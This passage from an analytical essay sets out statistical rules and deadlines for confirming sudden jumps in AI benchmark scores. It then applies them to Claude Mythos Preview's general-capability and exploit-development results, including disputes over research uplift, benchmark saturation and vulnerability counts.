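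Confirmation can be faster if the items are ready in advance and the tester doesn't have to finish a fixed number of attempts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests borrowing from sequential testing, a branch of statistics for data that arrive one result at a time. Suppose the old model is known to finish a task in 20% of attempts and the jump of interest is to 60%. Each success by the new model is three times as likely if the jump is real, and each failure is half as likely. The tester starts at 1, multiplies by 3 after a success and by ½ after a failure, and confirms the jump when the product reaches 100. If nothing has changed, the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%, however often the tester checks. Five successes in the first six attempts would be enough. A smaller gain takes longer to confirm, but the delay also matters less.

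The other objection is that a developer who dislikes the result can always call it an artifact, since every benchmark has some flaw. The evidence for that claim may also be private. When Anthropic explained why the rise in its index at Claude Mythos Preview did not come from AI doing the research, it called its interviews with staff the most direct evidence it had and the hardest to substantiate in public, though external reviewers received more detail. Anthropic was explaining the cause of the rise, not disputing that it was real, but a developer claiming an artifact could rely on equally private evidence.

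A developer's claim that a jump is spurious should count only if it names a specific flaw and a rerun without that flaw brings the score back to the trend. The number of reruns also has to be fixed beforehand. If a developer can repeat a test with 80% power three times and cancel the alarm if any one rerun fails to show the jump, a real jump will be confirmed only about half the time.

Neither rule helps if the developer never finishes the checks, so the trigger needs a deadline after which notice goes out anyway, marked as unconfirmed and listing the missing checks. This deadline causes more false warnings. If one in ten of the six false alarms a year is still unresolved at the deadline, 0.6 unconfirmed false notices go out each year, ten times as many as two independent stages would let through.

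A missed deadline is also evidence of a real jump, because developers have good reason to clear up false alarms quickly. An unconfirmed alarm alone has a likelihood ratio of about 16, well short of the roughly 120 needed to justify warning a rival government if a missed jump is only twice as bad as a false warning. Suppose that developers clear 95% of false alarms in time and confirm only half of the real jumps. A missed deadline is then ten times as likely after a real jump as after a false alarm, which raises the ratio to 160. These shares are invented, and a few years of records from a working trigger would allow better estimates. Until then, an unconfirmed notice should go first to a domestic regulator, where a false alarm does less damage than abroad.

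Thirty days would be a reasonable starting deadline for confirming a jump in scores, because it is comfortably shorter than the average gap between records. Confirming a complete success on one of the listed tasks takes only a transcript review and some reruns, so a week should be enough. Someone other than the developer has to decide on extensions, or the deadline will move whenever the result is unwelcome.

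## Applying the tests to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners, mainly because the model was so good at attacking software. Anthropic described "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks". Other analysts, working partly from the same numbers, found that the model was a month or two ahead of schedule. Nobody had agreed on a confirmation procedure beforehand, so we can apply the eight steps only in hindsight, to evidence gathered for other purposes.

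### Anthropic's slope ratio

The claim about the trend rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic combined Epoch AI's public data with its internal results, covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Few models and tests link the two sets, so Anthropic warns against comparing its index values directly with the public ones. It fitted a two-piece line to its own record-setting models, trying the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The table gives the lowest and highest ratios.

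| Breakpoint | Slope before (points a year) | Slope after (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

If the breakpoint is at Opus 4.6, a single model released two months later determines the second slope, and slopes over such short gaps are unstable. Mythos Preview's distance from the old trend is easier to interpret. In its documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted one straight line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at that rate.

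Anthropic's error bars come from 100 refits of the index, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks. They probably understate the effect of benchmark selection, which Anthropic calls its greatest uncertainty, because any two refits share at least three-quarters of their benchmarks and so differ less than indices built from different benchmarks would. For a plain average, the spread of such refits is half the standard error that applies if the benchmarks are a random draw from a larger pool. *How good is Mythos?* read the bars off Anthropic's chart and converted them to Epoch AI's scale, where they extend about 3 points either side of the estimate. Doubling them gives about 6 points either side, which is about as large as the measured excess.

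The error bars for Mythos Preview are also wider than those for older models because most of the benchmarks are too easy to measure its capability precisely.

### The next release

Opus 4.7 followed nine days later. It was about 1.0 point above the same line, within the error bars and less than a month ahead of trend. Because it scored below Mythos Preview, it had no effect on Anthropic's slope ratio, which counts only record-setting models. The ratio therefore can't reflect a return to trend until a later model beats the outlier.

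The most likely explanation for the jump is the model's size. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi argues that Mythos should be above trend because it is larger than Opus, and thinks Anthropic had worked out how to train a model of that size usefully. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, infers from its price, about five times higher, that it may be about five times as large. If extra computing power produced the gain, the jump may be temporary, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Anthropic has not published how much computing power it used, so outsiders can't check this.

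According to thezvi, the later results behind METR's ratio of 1.9 show both a step at Mythos and a faster pace. The April data were compatible with either.

### Why Anthropic did not credit AI

A real jump would set off Anthropic's own trigger only if AI had plausibly caused much of it. Anthropic gave several reasons for thinking that AI had not. Staff who worked on the main advances said in interviews that they had made them without significant help from AI. The bend reflects work done with earlier models, so it is not evidence of what Mythos Preview will contribute. When Anthropic followed up several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution, the contributions turned out to be smaller than claimed.

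The remaining reason is that higher staff productivity doesn't speed up research proportionally, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this figure with a simple model. If AI multiplies the speed of everyone's work by u, the overall pace of AI progress is multiplied by

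(2/3) × u^0.55 + 1/3

The model assumes that two-thirds of progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from larger training runs. The exponent is below 1 because faster staff still have to wait for experiments. An uplift of 4 gives 1.75 times the normal pace of progress, 5.3 gives twice, and 40 would give more than five times.

Redwood Research considers exponents between 0.3 and 0.7 plausible, which puts the result for an uplift of 4 between 1.3 and 2.1. It guesses that the true uplift was only about 1.55, which speeds up progress by about a fifth. Redwood is therefore more doubtful than Anthropic that a fourfold uplift occurred, but more worried about what one would mean. Anthropic later described the survey as an informal Slack poll with 130 responses.

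Redwood Research also objects to the argument that the measurement is backward-looking. It argues that if weaker models had sped up research enough to bend the curve, a stronger one should speed it up more.

### One company's trend or everyone's

The technology writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's index values to Epoch AI's scale and compared Mythos Preview with other companies' models. According to thezvi's summary, Mythos Preview broke the trend for Claude models but not the trend across all laboratories, because Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research disputed that the analysis was meaningful.

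The conversion is unreliable. Todd was told that Anthropic had fixed its scale with the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later and stronger one. If so, the gap between the two models that define the scale is too small, which stretches the scale and inflates values above the higher of the two. Correcting this would bring Mythos Preview closer to the trend.

*How good is Mythos?* reached a similar conclusion without relying only on the conversion. From the public benchmarks Anthropic had reported, it estimated an index value of 160.35, which put the model one month ahead of the frontier (range −1 to 3.7 months). Replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro and adding some missing benchmarks raised the estimate to 161.5, or two months ahead (range 0.3 to 4.5 months). A conversion like Naam's gave 161. That was 1.4 points above Epoch AI's September trend line, which rises 14 points a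 year and put the frontier at about 159.6 on the day of the announcement.

Even that lead may come from how the models were dated. The analysis dated other models by their general release but Mythos Preview by its announcement, and four weeks later it still had no general release. Dating it a month later reduces the lead by 1.2 points.

Naam's finding is consistent with Anthropic's. Opus 4.5 was about 3 points behind the frontier in November 2025. In the 4.4 months until Mythos Preview, the frontier gained about 5 points. A company that goes from 3 points behind to 1 point ahead in that time gains 9 points, so its slope is about 1.8 times the frontier's, which accounts for nearly all of Anthropic's lower ratio.

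Which trend matters depends on the decision. thezvi thinks Mythos should be compared with earlier Claude models, because it will have the same relative weaknesses on the index. If it no longer underperforms, forecasts for the next Claude should rise. That argument is sound for a company setting its own safeguards, but a government that wants to know whether AI as a whole has sped up needs the trend for all laboratories.

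### METR's reading

METR measured an early version of Mythos Preview and put its 50% time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Opus 4.6 had been at about 12 hours two months earlier. A doubling time of three to four months implied 17 to 19 hours for April. Todd used the correlation between Anthropic's index and METR's results to predict about 40 hours, which would have been a large jump. Both predictions are inside METR's interval, so the measurement can't distinguish between them.

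Wildeford, a forecaster, worried that Mythos had "broken" METR's graph. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replies that this is true only at 50% success, and that there is plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. This point is useful because requiring a higher success rate moves the estimate towards shorter tasks, of which METR has more. Marcus adds that the graph covers only software tasks, so it can't establish a jump in general ability.

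### Exploit development

An attacker has to find a weakness in software (a vulnerability) and then build something that uses it (an exploit). Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into a separate index. On that index, Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5.

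About a month earlier, *How good is Mythos?* had pooled the security tests available then and put Mythos Preview only 0.75 months ahead and GPT-5.5 1.36 months ahead. Epoch AI gives two reasons for the confusion. Some testers had used the early version of the model, which was very close to GPT-5.5, rather than the much stronger April version that partners received. Many of the first comparisons also relied on nearly saturated tests, and two benchmarks with more room for higher scores, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared only later.

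The two analyses disagree most clearly about CyberGym, a test in which a model has to reproduce known vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on it and GPT-5.5 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* calls this the strongest evidence against a large jump, because it considers the benchmark unsaturated. Epoch AI considers it essentially saturated, partly because about 5% of its descriptions are too vague and the prompt doesn't make clear that a model may use only the given vulnerability. The 1.3-point gap is small if the highest achievable score is 95%, but about 4.5 times as large in units of ability if it is 85%.

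Epoch AI's index has weaknesses too. Most of its scores come from single attempts, but some count a task as solved if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts succeeds, and many of the scores come from the developers' own documents. Epoch AI also had to guess the benchmarks' ceilings. It set ExploitGym's at 65% because the benchmark's creators estimated that only 60–70% of its vulnerabilities allow a full exploit, though the results hardly change with any ceiling of 50% or more.

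The same two models did unusually well on AISI's tests, and in May AISI said it was "too early to tell" whether they marked a lasting change of pace.

### More vulnerabilities, more money

The evidence about finding vulnerabilities is weaker. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations, including partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software with Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

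Spending rose at the same time. Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and OpenAI had started its own programme. A count 262% above the baseline is 3.6 times the baseline, so the count would have risen just as far without a better model if the organisations had spent 3.6 times as much on searching and found as many vulnerabilities per dollar as before. Separating the two effects would require giving an older model the same budget on the same code, and Epoch AI cites no such comparison.

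The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, come closest to a direct comparison with earlier AI scanners. They had already used several before Mythos Preview examined the code. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier scanners. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

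### Two bugs behind 250 attempts

Anthropic tested whether models could write exploits for Firefox 147, a version of the web browser whose vulnerabilities had since been fixed. Each model was given 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and asked to turn one into an exploit that could copy a secret file. Each model made five attempts from each group, 250 in all, against a set-up without some of the browser's normal defences. An attempt received full marks if the model ran its own code and half marks if it gained partial control. Opus 4.6 had earlier succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did far better.

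Almost every successful attempt used the same two bugs, whichever group the model started from. Every attempt gave access to all the crashes, so the 50 groups were starting points, not separate problems. By the coin formula, a score near 50% on 250 attempts has a standard error of 3 points, which is the right figure for how often the model can exploit this version of Firefox. If the model either always or never exploits a given bug, an estimate of the share of such bugs it can exploit rests on a sample of two and has a standard error of 35 points.

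Anthropic then removed the two bugs and ran the test again. Mythos Preview was still well ahead, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than before. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspected that Sonnet had recognised the best two bugs but couldn't exploit them, and that it explored more widely once they were gone.

Across both versions, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct bugs and Opus 4.6 exploited one. If we treat each bug as an item, three favour Mythos Preview and none favours Opus 4.6. That split would occur one time in eight if the models were equally good. The difference on these particular bugs is far too large to be luck, but we can't tell from this test how far it extends to other software.

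### The eight steps

| Step | General capability | Exploit development |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rule fixed beforehand | Failed | Failed |
| 2. Replay and simulation | Replay run, results not reported | Not run |
| 3. Earlier model in the same harness | Unclear | Passed on the main tests |
| 4. Comparison item by item | Could not be run from public data | Possible on one benchmark, not done |
| 5. Graded score beside the all-or-nothing one | Passed | Passed |
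| 6. New items and transcripts | Doubtful | Mostly passed |
| 7. Room at the top | Failed | Passed on the newer benchmarks |
| 8. Each benchmark dropped in turn | Direction held, size did not | Not reported |

Anthropic introduced its index with the model it was judging, and Epoch AI built the security index after the argument had started, so neither supplied a rule fixed beforehand. Todd did propose in advance to check whether the next one or two major releases would also be above trend. Claude Fable 5 was half a point above the trend line on Epoch AI's public index in June, which is no evidence of a faster pace.

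Anthropic replayed its index on past releases but didn't report how many of those releases had looked like a break when they appeared. The trend contained only eight record-setting models, so even a replay with no false breaks would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of 31%.

**Same harness.** AISI gave the models it compared the same token budget, and Anthropic used the same set-up for all models in the Firefox test. The general index mixes Anthropic's runs with scores that Epoch AI collected for other companies' models, so the harnesses may differ.

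Outsiders can't pair models' results item by item on Anthropic's internal benchmarks. They could on ExploitBench, which reports how far each model got on each of 41 vulnerabilities. Epoch AI had those figures but used only the averages.

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom thezvi quotes, attributes the apparent leap in hacking skill to the choice of measure, since scores on Cybench, a set of security puzzles, had risen from 17% to 100% over eighteen months. But ExploitBench gives credit for each of 16 steps towards full control of the program, and it is among the benchmarks where Mythos Preview gained most, so the scoring rule can't explain the whole lead. For general capability, the index already corrects for the S-shaped relationship between ability and score.

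**New items and transcripts.** Programming benchmarks are the weak point of the general evidence. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI had found at least 82 of the 500 tasks faulty, so it must have passed more than half of the faulty ones. Anthropic used an AI judge to estimate how likely it was that the model had memorised each solution, and ruled out memorisation as the main reason for the model's gains on these benchmarks. *How good is Mythos?* read the median estimates off a chart as 42% for SWE-bench Pro and 35% for SWE-bench Verified, though SWE-bench Pro is supposed to be the cleaner benchmark. Either SWE-bench Pro has leaked more than people thought or the judge is unreliable.

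Outside testers also tried an early version of Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine-learning task, which it can't have memorised. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, and Opus 4.6 found two. If the ten outcomes were independent and the models equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to Mythos Preview about a quarter of the time.

In exploit development, Mythos Preview found and exploited vulnerabilities that nobody had reported before, so their details can't have been in its training data. This is the best protection against leaks, but the evidence comes largely from Anthropic and its partners. ExploitBench and ExploitGym use known vulnerabilities, whose published descriptions may have helped every model.

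Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge on all ten attempts, so the benchmark can't measure how much better it is than its predecessors. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's general index have a milder form of the same problem.

**Dropping benchmarks.** Anthropic found that the slope ratio stayed relatively stable when it removed whole families of benchmarks, but wrote that the degree of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method. In the higher of the two estimates in *How good is Mythos?*, removing SWE-bench Pro alone lowers the index value by 0.9 points, a little under half of that estimate's lead over the frontier. Epoch AI attributes much of the gain in its security index to ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and a benchmark of attacks on digital contracts, but doesn't report the lead with each of these removed in turn.

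### General capability

The evidence supports a one-off step in Anthropic's own models but does not confirm a jump at the frontier. An alarm set at 5 index points above the trend, as in the earlier example, would have gone off on Anthropic's line, where the excess was 5.8 points, but not on the line for all laboratories. The excess there was about 1.4 points, and the choice of release date could account for most of it. The alarm on Anthropic's line would have justified a rerun on new and harder benchmarks, but not a warning to another government that AI progress had sped up.

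### Exploit development

The jump in exploit development is probably real, because Mythos Preview was ahead on both graded and all-or-nothing scores, on public benchmarks and in AISI's simulated networks. It was also ahead on the Firefox test, which was not part of Epoch AI's index. The size of the jump is uncertain, with estimates ranging from 3 to 13 months. A notice should therefore have named exploit development and the April version, stated that range, and made no claim about finding vulnerabilities.

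Confirmation would also have come late, because the first public tests in April were too small or too close to saturation to separate the model from its rivals, and Epoch AI published its index on 11 June, 65 days after the announcement. With a 30-day deadline, an unconfirmed notice would have gone out in early May.
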